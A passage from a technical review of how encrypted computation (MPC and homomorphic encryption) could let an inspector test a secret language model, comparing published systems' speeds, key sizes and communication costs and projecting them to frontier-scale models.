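A single bit reveals far less, since it can at best halve the number of possibilities. But an inspector who can choose the thresholds can find one reading to 16 bits of precision with 16 yes-or-no tests, halving the range each time, so 65,536 tests could determine a whole activation to that precision. The owner should therefore insist on a fixed number of probes and thresholds, which the inspector commits to in advance. The parties could also release only the number of prompts that gave a positive result.

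The inspector also has to be careful about which results the owner sees. If the prompts are public, the owner knows every activation h and could solve for the probe p from 4,096 exact scores on linearly independent activations. A few long documents contain enough tokens for this. Even yes-or-no results for individual prompts would give the owner labelled examples for training a copy of the probe.

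### Appraisals and audits that people have built

The published computation closest to a secret probe was designed for a different problem. *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun, 2022) describes a company that wants to know, before buying a dataset, whether the data would improve its model. The seller won't show the data, and the company won't show the model.

The inner product v·g estimates how training on the seller's data would change the model's test loss. The vector g is the gradient of the loss on the seller's data, which indicates how training on that data would change the weights. The vector v combines the average gradient on the company's own test data with the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives. The company can compute v on its own machine without MPC. The company and the seller then use MPC to compute g from the secret model and the secret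 data, and to take its inner product with v, which also stays secret.

This is the same final step as a linear probe. Xu and colleagues ran it, but on logistic regressions, which have only one layer. The models classified handwritten digits, small pictures of planes and cars, and tumours described by 30 measurements, so the largest probably had no more than several thousand weights. Computing g for a language model would require a forward and backward pass through every layer.

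An appraisal took about as much private computation as one pass of training on the seller's data. In a test on ten sets of digits with different numbers of wrong labels, the appraisals had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true order. Training the model under MPC could produce a perfect ranking, but that took four times as long and depended on a good learning rate, which is hard to tune when nobody can watch the training.

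Xu and colleagues also suggest releasing only one bit, which shows whether the value clears a threshold the company set beforehand. They acknowledge that a determined party could still reconstruct the data or the model by making many queries.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general auditing system called Arc. It gives each client a short cryptographic receipt that ties a prediction to the model and training data behind it. The client can later ask for an audit under MPC, such as an explanation of the prediction, and the receipt prevents anyone from swapping in a different model or dataset. Arc tolerates malicious parties and identifies anyone who makes the audit fail.

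Arc accepts audits only of predictions that the system made, which stops people from inventing queries to extract secrets. A system for activation probes could use a similar rule and accept only directions that the inspector had committed to. Lycklama and colleagues also note that audit methods based on activations or gradients mostly use the same operations as inference and training, so existing protocols can be adapted to some extent. This supports the idea that an encrypted probe is feasible wherever an encrypted forward pass is, but Arc is not an activation probe for language models.

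### Gradients and tuning

Gradients take more computation than activations because they require a backward pass, in which the machines go through the layers in reverse to calculate how each one affected the result. Luo and colleagues measured this under MPC for one training step of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with 24 layers and about 355 million weights. They used texts of 512 tokens and a fast local network.

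| Method | Forward pass | Backward pass | Update | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training all the weights | 216 s | 555 s | 21 s | 971 GB |
| Prompt tuning with gradients | 273 s | 605 s | 4 s | 1,116 GB |
| Prompt tuning without a backward pass | 174 s | none | 0.1 s | 205 GB |
| The same, with simpler attention | 54 s | none | 0.1 s | 57 GB |

In the first row, computing a gradient took about 3.6 times as long as a forward pass alone. On a simulated long-distance connection of 100 megabits per second, the backward pass took 65 minutes, a delay that would matter if the inspector and owner were in different countries.

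An inspector who only wants to know how sensitive the model is along one secret direction could avoid the backward pass. The inspector could run the model twice, shifting the activation slightly forward along that direction in one run and backward in the other, and compare the results. This would take two forward passes instead of the equivalent of 3.6. But MPC rounds its numbers, so a very small shift might disappear, and a full gradient with thousands of entries would need thousands of runs. These figures are also calculated rather than measured, and nobody appears to have tried the method on a secret model.

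*SecP-Tuning* avoids gradients in a different way. Prompt tuning leaves the weights unchanged and searches for vectors, here 50, that improve the model's performance on a task when placed before the text. The data's owner picks candidate vectors and splits them, along with the text, into shares for two servers. The servers run the model under MPC and return shares of its output. The data's owner calculates the error in plaintext on its own machine and uses an evolutionary search to pick better candidates. The search needs only the errors, and it can make up to 8,000 calls to the model.

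Luo and colleagues report that each step of this is about 12 times faster than training all the weights, with 17 times less communication, and 16 times faster than prompt tuning with gradients, with 20 times less. The 12 is based on a total of 652 seconds for training all the weights, but the separate times add up to 792, which would make the speed-up about 14. The savings over a whole run were smaller. On a set of film reviews, tuning took 8.8 hours and exchanged 14 terabytes, compared with 66 hours and 67 terabytes for training all the weights. On news articles, it took 10.4 hours instead of 75, and accuracy fell from 88.4% to 82.1%.

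Much of the speed-up comes from replacing softmax attention with an approximation that is easier to compute under MPC. This replacement cuts the time for a step from 174 seconds to 54, but on one set of reviews it reduced accuracy from 91.5% to 85.2%. An inspector who wants to test the unaltered model would have to accept the slower time.

An inspector could still use the method to search for vectors that bring out a capability the model normally hides, without showing the owner what it was looking for. However, the inspector would see the model's output at every step, and thousands of unrounded outputs could reveal a lot about the weights. The system also assumes semi-honest parties and a trusted dealer. Like Xu and colleagues' appraisals, it runs on CrypTen, with its less secure rounding shortcut.

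The inspector would have to change the weights to check whether a little retraining removes a model's safeguards. In *FELID*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use homomorphic encryption to train a small add-on to the weights on encrypted data. They report fine-tuning a two-layer model with a batch of 16 texts in 650 seconds, eight times faster than the previous best system. They also replace softmax. Their security model covers only the client's data, so an owner would need further protection for the weights.

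## Measured costs on language models

Rajore and colleagues tested most directly how much mutual privacy slows down a model evaluation. They timed the same models on an unprotected machine, in an enclave, and under MPC with Sigma. They evaluated Llama-2-7B on LAMBADA, 5,153 passages whose last word the model has to predict. Each machine had one H100, an Nvidia graphics processor for data centres. The MPC run used two machines, connected at 24 gigabits per second.

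| Llama-2-7B on LAMBADA | Unprotected | Enclave | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per passage | 0.0530 s | 0.0535 s | 12.27 s |
| Time for 5,153 passages | 4.6 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 17.6 hours |
| Data exchanged | 25.5 GB | 25.5 GB | 198,997 GB |

MPC took about 232 times as long as the unprotected run. It exchanged about 38.6 gigabytes per passage, more than the other two methods needed to transfer the whole model and test set once.

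Rajore and colleagues averaged their times over ten samples of 100 tokens each, so the times for the full test are calculated from those averages. The MPC time includes communication. The protocol hid the passages and the weights but not the architecture, and it assumed semi-honest parties and a trusted dealer.

### The slowdown depends on the baseline

The same experiments included Airavata, a Hindi model of the same size and family as Llama-2-7B. Under MPC it took 12.16 seconds per item, almost exactly as long as Llama-2-7B. Without MPC it took 0.0083 seconds, so the slowdown was about 1,460 times, compared with 232 times for Llama-2-7B.

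The MPC times barely differ, so the gap comes from the unprotected runs. Rajore and colleagues don't explain why one model ran six times faster than the other, but a difference in numerical precision or software could account for it. The slowdown for BERT-Base, a much smaller language model, was about 965 times. The 232-times slowdown is the lowest for any model they tested, and an inspector planning a test would do better to rely on the 12 seconds.

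The data volumes are also less certain than the times. Evaluating Airavata required exchanging about 15 gigabytes per item, well under half as much as for Llama-2-7B. Rajore and colleagues timed both models on 100-token samples but reported the data for entire test sets, so the gap may be due to different item lengths in the two sets.

### Keys that the timing leaves out

Sigma needs fresh keys from the dealer for every prompt. Rajore and colleagues do not say how long the keys take to generate or deliver, so their 12-second figure probably covers only the online part of the protocol, after the keys have arrived.

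Ma and colleagues measured the keys separately. They ran Sigma and their own system, FuseFSS, on LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of Llama-2-7B. Each party had one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation graphics card.

| Prompt length | Sigma, online time | Sigma, keys | FuseFSS, online time | FuseFSS, keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 6.1 s | 72 GB | 5.6 s | 69 GB |
| 32 tokens | 7.7 s | 96 GB | 6.5 s | 90 GB |
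| 64 tokens | 10.9 s | 146 GB | 8.9 s | 134 GB |

Sigma's keys grow by about 1.5 gigabytes per token. At that rate, a 100-token prompt would need around 200 gigabytes and a 128-token prompt around 250, close to the 256 that Xue and colleagues cite.

Sigma's dealer generated the keys for the 64-token prompt in 6.4 seconds. Sending the 200 gigabytes of keys over a single 24-gigabit link would take about 67 seconds, more than five times as long as the online run. The dealer could avoid this delay by delivering the keys on disks before the test.

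Some of this material may be reusable. If the straight-line trend continues down to zero tokens, about 48 gigabytes remain for LLaMA-7B and 57 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, or around seven bytes per weight for both. This suggests that the fixed part is mostly masks for the weights, which the machines could keep for the whole test. Reusing the masks would save about a quarter of the storage for 100-token prompts, and a much larger share for very short ones.

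### How much faster FuseFSS is

Ma and colleagues report that, on BERT and GPT models with 128-token inputs, FuseFSS is 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than Sigma and its keys are 20% to 24% smaller. On BERT-Base, the online time fell from 1.61 to 1.15 seconds and the keys shrank from 18.1 to 13.7 gigabytes. On GPT-Neo, the slowest of these models, the time fell from 6.3 to 5.1 seconds and the keys shrank from 82 to 66 gigabytes.

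The improvement is smaller on the models that matter more for inspection. FuseFSS was 1.09 to 1.22 times faster on LLaMA-7B and 1.05 to 1.17 times on LLaMA-3.1-8B. For a 64-token prompt, LLaMA-3.1-8B took 10.6 seconds instead of 12.5 and still needed 160 gigabytes of keys.

This is probably because FuseFSS changes only the non-linear functions and the rescaling after multiplications. These operations took 56% of Sigma's online time on BERT-Base, but matrix products take a larger share of the time on bigger models. The LLaMA runs also had to stream their keys from the computer's main memory, which FuseFSS does little to speed up.

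The speedup from FuseFSS is uneven even within softmax. On BERT-Base, the exponentials and reciprocals became about 4.5 times faster, but finding the largest score became only 1.2 times faster and now takes almost half the softmax time.

### Distance between the machines

An inspector and an owner in different countries would also have to wait for messages to travel between them. Ma and colleagues estimate the online time on a slower network with the formula

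T = C + 2D/b + R × t.

Here C is the computing time, D the data each party sends, b the bandwidth, R the number of communication rounds, and t the round-trip time of a message.

The estimated time for Sigma on BERT-Base is 4.0 seconds on a local network with a bandwidth of 1 gigabyte per second and a round trip of 0.5 milliseconds. On a longer connection with 400 megabytes per second and a round trip of 4 milliseconds, the estimate is 11.1 seconds. That includes 1.3 seconds of computing, 5.3 seconds of data transfer and 4.5 seconds of waiting, and the waiting time implies that the protocol has about 1,130 rounds.

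At 100 milliseconds per round trip, which is typical between continents, network delay alone would take nearly two minutes per pass for this 12-layer model. The number of rounds seems to grow with the number of layers, since the estimates for the 24-layer BERT-large imply about twice as many. A 32-layer model such as Llama-2-7B would then need roughly 3,000 rounds, or five minutes of delay per pass.

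The parties could process many prompts at once to spread the waiting time across them, as long as they had enough memory and had already received the keys. They could also remove most of the delay by putting their machines next to each other and connecting them with a short cable. MPC does not require the machines to be far apart, and each side could guard its own.

### MPC without a dealer

*PUMA* (2023) was the first to run a model this large under MPC, and it did not use a dealer. Three servers ran LLaMA-7B on an eight-token input and produced one token in about 200 seconds, exchanging 1.8 gigabytes. Each server had 128 processor threads and a terabyte of memory, and a round trip between them took 0.1 milliseconds. The model produced the same tokens as it did without encryption.

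*Sigma* later ran the same model more than 30 times faster than *PUMA*, with a prompt twice as long. But it used graphics processors, and its timing excludes the time spent on 72 gigabytes of keys. The trust assumptions also differ, because *Sigma* relies on a dealer and *PUMA* relies on a third party.

Ma and colleagues also tried two systems that need neither a dealer nor a third party, BOLT and BumbleBee, on ordinary processors with 128-token inputs. To run BERT, BOLT took 295 seconds on one party's machine and 354 seconds on the other's, and the parties exchanged 58 gigabytes. BumbleBee took 290 seconds for BERT and 287 seconds for GPT-2. Sigma took 1.6 seconds for BERT-Base and 1.4 seconds for GPT-2.

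Ma and colleagues warn that these results are not directly comparable, since Sigma ran on graphics processors with ready-made keys. They also had trouble running BumbleBee's encrypted mode on a graphics processor. Still, BERT models have at most a few hundred million weights, so taking minutes per input is a bad sign for much larger models. The 12 seconds from TRUCE are little help in estimating how long an inspection would take if the two sides could not agree on a dealer.

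### Homomorphic encryption on BERT

Homomorphic encryption has become much faster on the same hardware. THOR, a 2025 system, took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base on a 128-token input with one A100 GPU. You et al. then ran THOR's published implementation with their own software, TurboFHE, in 24.6 seconds on one A100, 15.0 seconds on one H100 (the A100's successor) and 4.9 seconds on eight H100s.

TurboFHE kept THOR's data layout, polynomial approximations and encryption settings, so the 24-fold improvement came from software engineering, such as running encrypted operations more efficiently on the graphics processor and loading weights while other work continued. The comparison uses the 602 seconds reported in THOR's paper, so small differences between the machines may also have contributed.

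An improvement of this size should make readers cautious about old claims that homomorphic encryption is several orders of magnitude too slow, because some of them described immature software. But gains from fixing inefficient software cannot continue at this rate forever.

### Homomorphic encryption on Llama-3-8B

Several groups have now run all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B on 128 encrypted tokens. The figures for Sylph, a system by Park and colleagues, are taken from You and colleagues, who quote them for comparison.

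| System | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| THOR's layout, adapted by Fan and colleagues | One H100 | 1,652 s |
| Themis | One H100 | 366 s |
| Sylph | One RTX PRO 6000 | 116 s |
| TurboFHE | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| TurboFHE | One RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 s |
| TurboFHE | Eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| TurboFHE | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |
| Sylph | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 20 s |

The first two rows are a fair comparison because Fan and colleagues used the same model, input, encryption settings and hardware for both. Most of the gain came from handling the weights better. In one layer, Themis cut the time to pack and encode the weights from 30 seconds to about 1, and the time for all the products with those weights from 41 seconds to 5.

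The difference between Themis and TurboFHE is harder to interpret. Sylph's code was not public, so You and colleagues reimplemented its method, which encodes numbers differently for the matrix products. Their inputs also included two public tokens before the encrypted ones. Fan and colleagues decline to calculate speed-ups between papers, and published results in this field are rarely comparable.

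A test with Cerium, another recent system, suggests that speed depends heavily on the choice of method. When You et al. ran Cerium's version of Llama-3-8B with TurboFHE, one layer took 10.6 seconds on an H100. At that rate, 32 layers would take about 340 seconds, close to Themis's result. TurboFHE ran more than three times faster with Sylph's method than with Cerium's, although the inputs may not have been identical.

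Eight H100s finished a single prompt only 3.7 times faster than one H100 did, because some steps have to wait for others and the processors spend time exchanging data. An inspector with many prompts would finish sooner by giving each processor its own prompt. Eight H100s would finish eight prompts in 94.5 seconds this way, compared with 202 seconds if they worked together on each prompt in turn.

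The published timings leave out some work before and after the model's layers. Fan and colleagues time only the 32 layers, excluding the inspector's tokenising, lookup and encryption, and You and colleagues also checked accuracy on the vectors that come out of the last layer. To produce an answer, the model must then multiply the last of those vectors by another table of about half a billion weights. An owner who wants to keep that table secret has to do this under encryption too, though it would probably add little time for a single token. The timings also exclude the flooding noise that the owner needs to protect the weights from the inspector.

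Homomorphic encryption takes 94.5 seconds, nearly eight times as long as TRUCE's MPC run on a model of similar size, but it needs no dealer and much less communication. An encrypted 128-token prompt takes up about 0.64 gigabytes, plus the evaluation keys, so the two sides could be on different continents.

### Written answers take much longer

All the results for Llama models so far cover a single pass, which is enough only for a multiple-choice question. A 200-token answer needs 199 more passes, and each can start only after the previous token is generated.

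Each of these later passes processes only one new token instead of 128, but it still has to use all the weights and go through all 32 layers. Under homomorphic encryption, each layer also needs bootstrapping, which takes as long for a ciphertext holding one token as for one holding eight.

Yu and colleagues estimate that Cachemir takes 1.61 minutes (about 97 seconds) to generate each token with Llama-3-8B on one A100. Their example starts with a 64-token prompt and continues until the text is 512 tokens long. TurboFHE processes a 128-token prompt on the same type of processor in 157 seconds, less than twice as long as Cachemir takes to generate one token.

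At this speed, a 200-token answer would take about 5.4 hours. Without encryption, an A100 can read all the model's weights from memory in about 8 milliseconds, which is roughly the minimum time per token. Encrypted generation is therefore about 12,000 times slower.

Yu and colleagues estimated the time for a complete run by measuring the parts of one layer, which add up to 3.02 seconds, and multiplying by 32. Bootstrapping accounts for 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds. The prepared weights take up hundreds of gigabytes and the card has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so a complete run could take longer than estimated if the computer has to keep moving weights in and out.

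The Cachemir paper reports that its system is 49 times faster than MOAI and 67 times faster than THOR, but the older systems' times are also estimates, calculated from the number of operations and the average time for each. Both comparisons are for ordinary processors, on which Cachemir would take more than four hours per token. A large advantage is plausible because neither older system could store and reuse its work on earlier tokens, but the exact ratios deserve little weight.

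Cachemir's data layout also makes the prompt slower to process. Its 3.02 seconds per layer include 0.38 seconds for processing the prompt (prefill), averaged over the generated tokens. If Yu and colleagues averaged over all 448 generated tokens, the 64-token prompt took about an hour and a half to process. A better system might use TurboFHE for the prompt and Cachemir for the answer, but it would have to rearrange the encrypted data from one layout to the other. Newer work also targets generation. *ROSETTA* (2026), for example, combines CKKS with TFHE, another homomorphic scheme.

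Generation under MPC should be faster, though the evidence is indirect. In Ma and colleagues' results for Sigma on LLaMA-7B, the time for each pass is close to a fixed 4.5 seconds plus about 0.1 seconds per token. A one-token pass would then take about 4.5 seconds, and the 200-token answer about 15 minutes. If every pass needed a full set of keys, the answer would use nearly 10 terabytes of keys. Reusing the masks for the weights could reduce this to several hundred gigabytes.

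### The 1,000-prompt test

These measurements roughly indicate how long the 1,000-prompt test would take on a model with seven or eight billion weights, using prompts of 100 to 128 tokens. There are two cases. In the first, each prompt needs a single pass, as in a multiple-choice test, and in the second, the model writes a 200-token answer to each prompt.

| Method | Hardware | One pass per prompt | 200-token answers |
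|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected or in an enclave | One graphics processor | About 1 minute | Under an hour |
| MPC with a dealer | Two graphics processors | 3.4 hours | About 10.5 days |
| Homomorphic encryption | One graphics processor | 26 hours | About 224 days |
| Homomorphic encryption | Eight, working separately | 3.3 hours | About 28 days |

The single-pass figures follow directly from the results of Rajore and colleagues for MPC and of You and colleagues for an H100. The times for written answers are less reliable, because they use Yu and colleagues' estimate for an A100 and, for MPC, the extrapolated 4.5 seconds per pass. None of the MPC figures include making or delivering the keys.

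A multiple-choice test on a model of this size is feasible today. It would take just over a day with homomorphic encryption on a single processor, or an afternoon with MPC. The two machines in the MPC test would exchange between 15 and 39 terabytes, depending on which of Rajore and colleagues' data volumes applies. This is manageable at 24 gigabits per second, but sending 39 terabytes over an ordinary office connection of 1 gigabit per second would take more than three and a half days.

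Written answers are much harder. The inspector could run prompts in parallel on 100 processors, which would reduce the 224 days to a little over two. It could also fill each ciphertext with tokens from eight prompts, which would share the bootstrapping, the slowest part of the work. Yu and colleagues say that Cachemir can benefit from this batching, but they measured only one prompt at a time. Batching would help most when the answers are about the same length.

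If a second language model marked the answers inside the protocol, its passes would add to these times.

Longer prompts would slow the test further. When Ma and colleagues increased BERT-Base's input from 128 to 512 tokens, Sigma's online time rose from 1.6 to 7.7 seconds and each party's traffic from 1.1 to 8.6 gigabytes. The traffic grew faster than the prompt because attention compares each token with every other. A 128-token prompt is about 100 words of English, but many tests of advanced models involve long documents or many steps using software tools.

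An inspector can avoid some of this overhead if only part of the prompt is secret. Fan and colleagues report that Park and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on a 4,096-token input in 85 seconds on eight RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards by encrypting only the last 128 tokens. An inspector could use the same method to ask a short secret question about a long public document.

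## Surveys and projections to frontier scale

The largest public models have around a trillion weights, over 100 times as many as the Llama models in the timings so far. Nobody has published a complete MPC or homomorphic run near that size. Any estimate for a frontier model therefore has to combine results from smaller systems and extrapolate, and both steps are difficult.

### Sixty-two systems that can hardly be compared

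Das and colleagues collected 62 systems published between 2022 and 2026, of which 49 protect both the inputs and the weights. They recorded the conditions behind each system's main result, and then applied eight tests to every possible pair of systems, 1,891 in all:

- Privacy: do both systems hide the same things?
- Threat: do they make the same assumptions about who takes part and who might cheat?
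- Workload: do they run the same kind of model on the same kind of task?
- Fidelity: do they change or approximate the model to the same degree?
- Cost: do the timings cover the same stages, such as preprocessing?
- Amortisation: do both give the time for a single query, or both the average over a batch?
- Network: are the connections similar?
- Reporting: do both papers give enough detail to check?

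Only one pair of papers, Euston and NEXUS, passed all eight tests. The workload test left 395 pairs, and the fidelity test reduced them to 277. The threat, privacy and cost tests cut the number to 58, and the last three tests left only this pair. It passed because one team had reimplemented the other's system, but the two papers still differ on whether the total time includes the user's own preparation.

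The tests are strict, because a pair also fails if either paper leaves out a detail. But even when Das and colleagues counted every missing detail as a match, only 93 pairs qualified, about 5% of the total. Most pairs fail because the papers really conflict, especially in the threats they assume, which differ in 1,422 pairs. An inspector comparing two timings may therefore be comparing a system that needs a trusted dealer with one that doesn't.

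Das and colleagues also asked what caused each paper's reported improvement. Better cryptography contributed to the improvement in 49 papers and was the main cause in 22, but it was never the only cause. The others included newer hardware, altered models, weaker security assumptions and different ways of counting time.

I would give the count of zero less weight than the rest of the survey, because one secondary change is enough to disqualify a paper and deciding on the main cause takes judgement. A language model that labelled the papers independently agreed with the researchers on only 37 of the 62. Still, we can't assume a reported speed-up will hold on a different model or machine without checking what produced it.

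Systems are easier to compare when they are run under the same conditions, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) did for a selection of them in *SoK: Private Transformer-Based Model Inference* ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security). Public code makes such comparisons easier. Fan and colleagues believe that Themis is the first open-source system to run all of Llama-3 with CKKS on graphics processors.

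### No growth since 2024

The largest model run with conventional protection had 0.34 billion weights in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, when Gupta and colleagues published Sigma. That was still the largest in July 2026, when Das and colleagues stopped collecting papers. They leave out two larger results. CryptoMoE ran a 16.4-billion-weight model that uses only about 2.8 billion of its weights for each token. FLUTE ran a 70-billion-weight model with only part of it encrypted.

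The three record-holders also offer different protection. The 2022 system needed only two parties, PUMA in 2023 needed three, and Sigma relies on a dealer and reports only its online time. If Das and colleagues had counted only complete two-party runs without a dealer, the record would be lower.

But the size of the largest model is a poor measure of progress. Researchers spent much of 2025 and 2026 speeding up models with seven or eight billion weights, and the time for an encrypted pass through Llama-3-8B on one H100 fell from 1,652 to 94.5 seconds.

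Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, after surveying 20 systems that use CKKS. They conclude that the method now works for models of up to eight billion weights, a size described as infeasible in earlier surveys. They estimate that encrypted inference is about 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference, and call it impractical for many applications where a person is waiting for the answer.

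A slowdown of four orders of magnitude agrees well with the estimate of 12,000 times for generating text with Cachemir. The slowdown for a single pass over a prompt is smaller, roughly 1,800 times if one compares TurboFHE on an H100 with Rajore and colleagues' unprotected run of a similar model. An inspector also doesn't need an answer within seconds, so a slowdown that would make a chatbot unusable might be acceptable for a test.

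### Projections for 70 and 405 billion weights

Das and colleagues estimated the cost for larger models from 256 published measurements of 20 systems. Where a paper reported several model sizes, they fitted a power law:

cost = k × P^β.

P is the number of weights, and k and β are constants fitted to that system. If β is 1, doubling the number of weights doubles the projected quantity. For the size of Sigma's keys, β is 0.72, so doubling the number of weights makes the keys about 1.65 times as large. For systems with only one large measurement, computation was assumed to grow in proportion to P, and the data exchanged in proportion to the square root of P.

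| Type of system | Published, 7–13 billion | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with a dealer (Sigma), online time only | 23–38 s | 115 s | 384 s |
| MPC with three parties (PUMA) | 164 s | 27 min | 2.6 h |
| Homomorphic encryption with MPC (BumbleBee) | 832 s | 2.3 h | 13 h |
| Homomorphic encryption (NEXUS), average in a batch of 32 | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |
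| Homomorphic encryption (NEXUS), single query | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

Das and colleagues say these times are for one forward pass, which produces one token. An ordinary 70-billion-weight model takes tens of milliseconds per token, so the private versions are three to five orders of magnitude slower.

Sigma would also need 1.4 terabytes of keys for a model with 70 billion weights and 4.9 terabytes for one with 405 billion. The survey's introduction describes the keys as a one-time setup, but the projections list them for every query. The projections must be right for most of the keys, because the machines can use each key only once. Delivering 1.4 terabytes at 9.4 gigabits per second takes about 20 minutes, ten times as long as the online run.

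### How far to trust the projections

To check the power law, Das and colleagues fitted it to Sigma's three smaller models and predicted the results for the 13-billion-weight one. Their predictions were within 8% for time, 3% for communication and 6% for keys. This is a good result, but the 13-billion-weight model is only about twice as large as the biggest one in the fit, while a 405-billion-weight model is 31 times as large as any model they had measured. Das and colleagues acknowledge that no power law can predict a sudden change, such as running out of memory.

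The curve for Sigma also looks a little too low. Its time rises from 23 to 38 seconds between 7 and 13 billion weights, which gives a β of about 0.8, but the projection from 13 to 70 billion assumes less than 0.7. The small models probably pull the exponent down, since matrix products take up a smaller share of their time. With a β of 0.8, a pass at 70 billion weights would take about 150 seconds instead of 115. If the time grew in proportion to the weights, the same pass would take 205 seconds, and a 405-billion-weight model would take 20 minutes instead of six.

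An error in the other direction affects written answers. Sigma's 255 gigabytes of keys for a seven-billion-weight model match the amount it needs to process a whole 128-token prompt, so the projected 115 seconds seems to cover processing a prompt and producing one token. Each later token should take less time if the machines can reuse their earlier work.

The projections for homomorphic encryption are already out of date because they start from NEXUS, which takes 28 minutes for a single query on four A100s. You and colleagues needed under three minutes on one A100 and 94.5 seconds on an H100. If time grows in proportion to the number of weights, the H100 result implies about 14 minutes for a 70-billion-weight model and 80 minutes for a 405-billion-weight model.

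At that rate, 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take 9.6 days on one H100 for the 70-billion-weight model and 55 days for the larger one. With 100 H100s, they would take about two and a half hours and 13 hours. The calculation assumes that the computer can move the larger model's weights in and out of memory fast enough, which nobody has tested. But it suggests that a short multiple-choice test of a very large model may be feasible.

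### Size, length and distance

The number of weights in a transformer grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of their width, while the number of activations grows with the number of layers times the width. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the work in matrix products but only doubles the work in softmax and similar functions. Both grow in proportion to the number of layers.

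Lengthening a prompt from 128 to 2,048 tokens multiplies most of the work by 16, but multiplies the number of token pairs that attention must compare by 256. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *FESC* that for long texts attention can take up most of the running time and exceed the available memory. They cite AEGIS, a homomorphic system that used four graphics processors to run BERT-base, a model with about 110 million weights, on 2,048 tokens.

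Generated text is worse than prompt text, because every token needs its own pass through all the layers.

Network delay matters mostly for MPC. Sigma's estimated times imply roughly 100 rounds per layer, so an 80-layer model such as Llama-3-70B would need around 7,500 rounds. At a tenth of a second per round between continents, the machines would wait over 12 minutes per pass. Processing many prompts together spreads this delay across them but doesn't reduce the amount of data exchanged. According to Das and colleagues, MPC and mixed systems would exchange 18 to 58 gigabytes per token for a model with 70 billion weights, which would take 24 to 77 minutes at 100 megabits per second.

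*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (2026) gives two reasons to prefer homomorphic encryption to MPC: MPC takes many rounds of communication, and it depends on the parties not colluding. The second reason matters less in an inspection without a dealer or helper, because the only parties are the inspector and the owner.

### A million tokens at one minute each

Suppose each of the 1,000 prompts needs an answer of 1,000 tokens, and the system generates one token per minute. This is faster than any of the projections for 70 billion weights, and faster than Cachemir's estimated 97 seconds for a model with eight billion. The test takes

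1,000 × 1,000 × 1 minute = 1,000,000 minutes,

or about 694 days if the system runs the prompts one after another.

The prompts don't depend on each other, so 1,000 identical systems could finish in 1,000 minutes, just under 17 hours, though they would still use 694 days of machine time in total. Adding more systems would not shorten the test further, because the tokens within an answer have to be generated one after another.

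Splitting each pass across several processors would shorten it only somewhat, because bootstrapping, which takes over half of Cachemir's time, is hard to split. You et al. reduced the time for one bootstrap from 18.8 milliseconds on one H100 to 11.5 on eight. Adding more cards made no difference with RTX 4090s, which have slower connections.

Batching saves hardware, but it can make each answer very slow. NEXUS's projected 7.6 minutes per token is an average over 32 queries, so a batch would take about four hours to produce one token for each of its prompts. Thirty-two groups of four A100s could process all 1,000 prompts at once, but producing 1,000 tokens one after another for each prompt would still take about 4,000 hours, or more than five months.

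Running in parallel doesn't reduce the total size of the keys either. If Sigma needed 1.4 terabytes for every token, a million tokens would require 1.4 exabytes. The total could be lower, because the machines could reuse the masks for the weights and a pass over a single token needs fewer keys than a pass over a prompt. But scaling the 1.5 gigabytes per token measured on LLaMA-7B by the number of activations still gives around 7.5 petabytes for the million tokens, and a dealer would have to generate and deliver all of it.

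Reasoning models make this harder because they may write thousands of tokens before they answer. At one minute per token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about a week, however many machines are available. Longer outputs also give small errors more chances to change the text. If the encrypted model picked a different token from the original once in 1,000 times, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of departing from the original somewhere, and everything after that point could differ.

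Tool use adds further delays. When a model searches a database or runs a program, its command is encrypted, so the inspector would have to decrypt it, run the tool on its own machine and encrypt the result. The model would then have to process the result, which might be thousands of tokens long, before continuing. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network could involve many such steps.

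If the tool searches the owner's private documents, the search needs protection as well. *SoK: Confidential Transformer Inference and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yaluhin, 2026) surveys systems that look up documents before answering and finds that no design yet keeps everything confidential from query to answer.

### Running one expert without revealing which

Many of the largest current models are mixtures of experts. Parts of each layer come in several versions, called experts, and a small network chooses one or a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have a huge number of weights but use only a fraction of them for any one token.

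Encryption makes it hard to keep the advantage of running only the chosen expert for each token. If the owner computes with its own plaintext weights, it must know which expert was chosen in order to run only that one, and the choice reveals something about the secret token. If the weights are in secret shares, both machines have to know which shares to use, so the inspector also learns how the model routes its tokens. Running every expert and hiding which result counts would prevent the leak, but would take as much computation as a model that always uses all its weights.

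*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead selects the weights under encryption. Suppose there are three experts with one weight each (7, 3 and 9), and the token needs the second expert.

1. The two machines use MPC to choose the expert, which gives them shares of the list (0, 1, 0). Neither can read the list.
2. The inspector encrypts its shares and sends them to the owner, who adds its own shares under the encryption. The owner now has the whole list in encrypted form.
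3. The owner computes 7 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 9 × 0 under the encryption and gets an encrypted 3, without knowing which weight it selected.
4. The owner multiplies the encrypted weight by the encrypted activation.

Only one expert goes through the full calculation. In exchange, the last step needs the slower kind of multiplication, between two ciphertexts.

Shen and colleagues report that a model 63 times larger took only 15.2 times as long to run. Compared with the best earlier protocols, their system was 1.3 to 3.8 times faster and exchanged 1.8 to 7.1 times less data.

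This is a useful saving, and it doesn't require replacing a deployed model that is already a mixture of experts. But the owner must still multiply every expert's weights by an encrypted 0 or 1, so the work still grows with the model's total size. Shen and colleagues also choose only one expert per token, and a model that uses eight would need eight encrypted selections. They probably started from a small model, since the largest mixture of experts that Das and colleagues mention has 16.4 billion weights, and the ratio may not hold for a model with a trillion weights.

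### Chips for encrypted arithmetic

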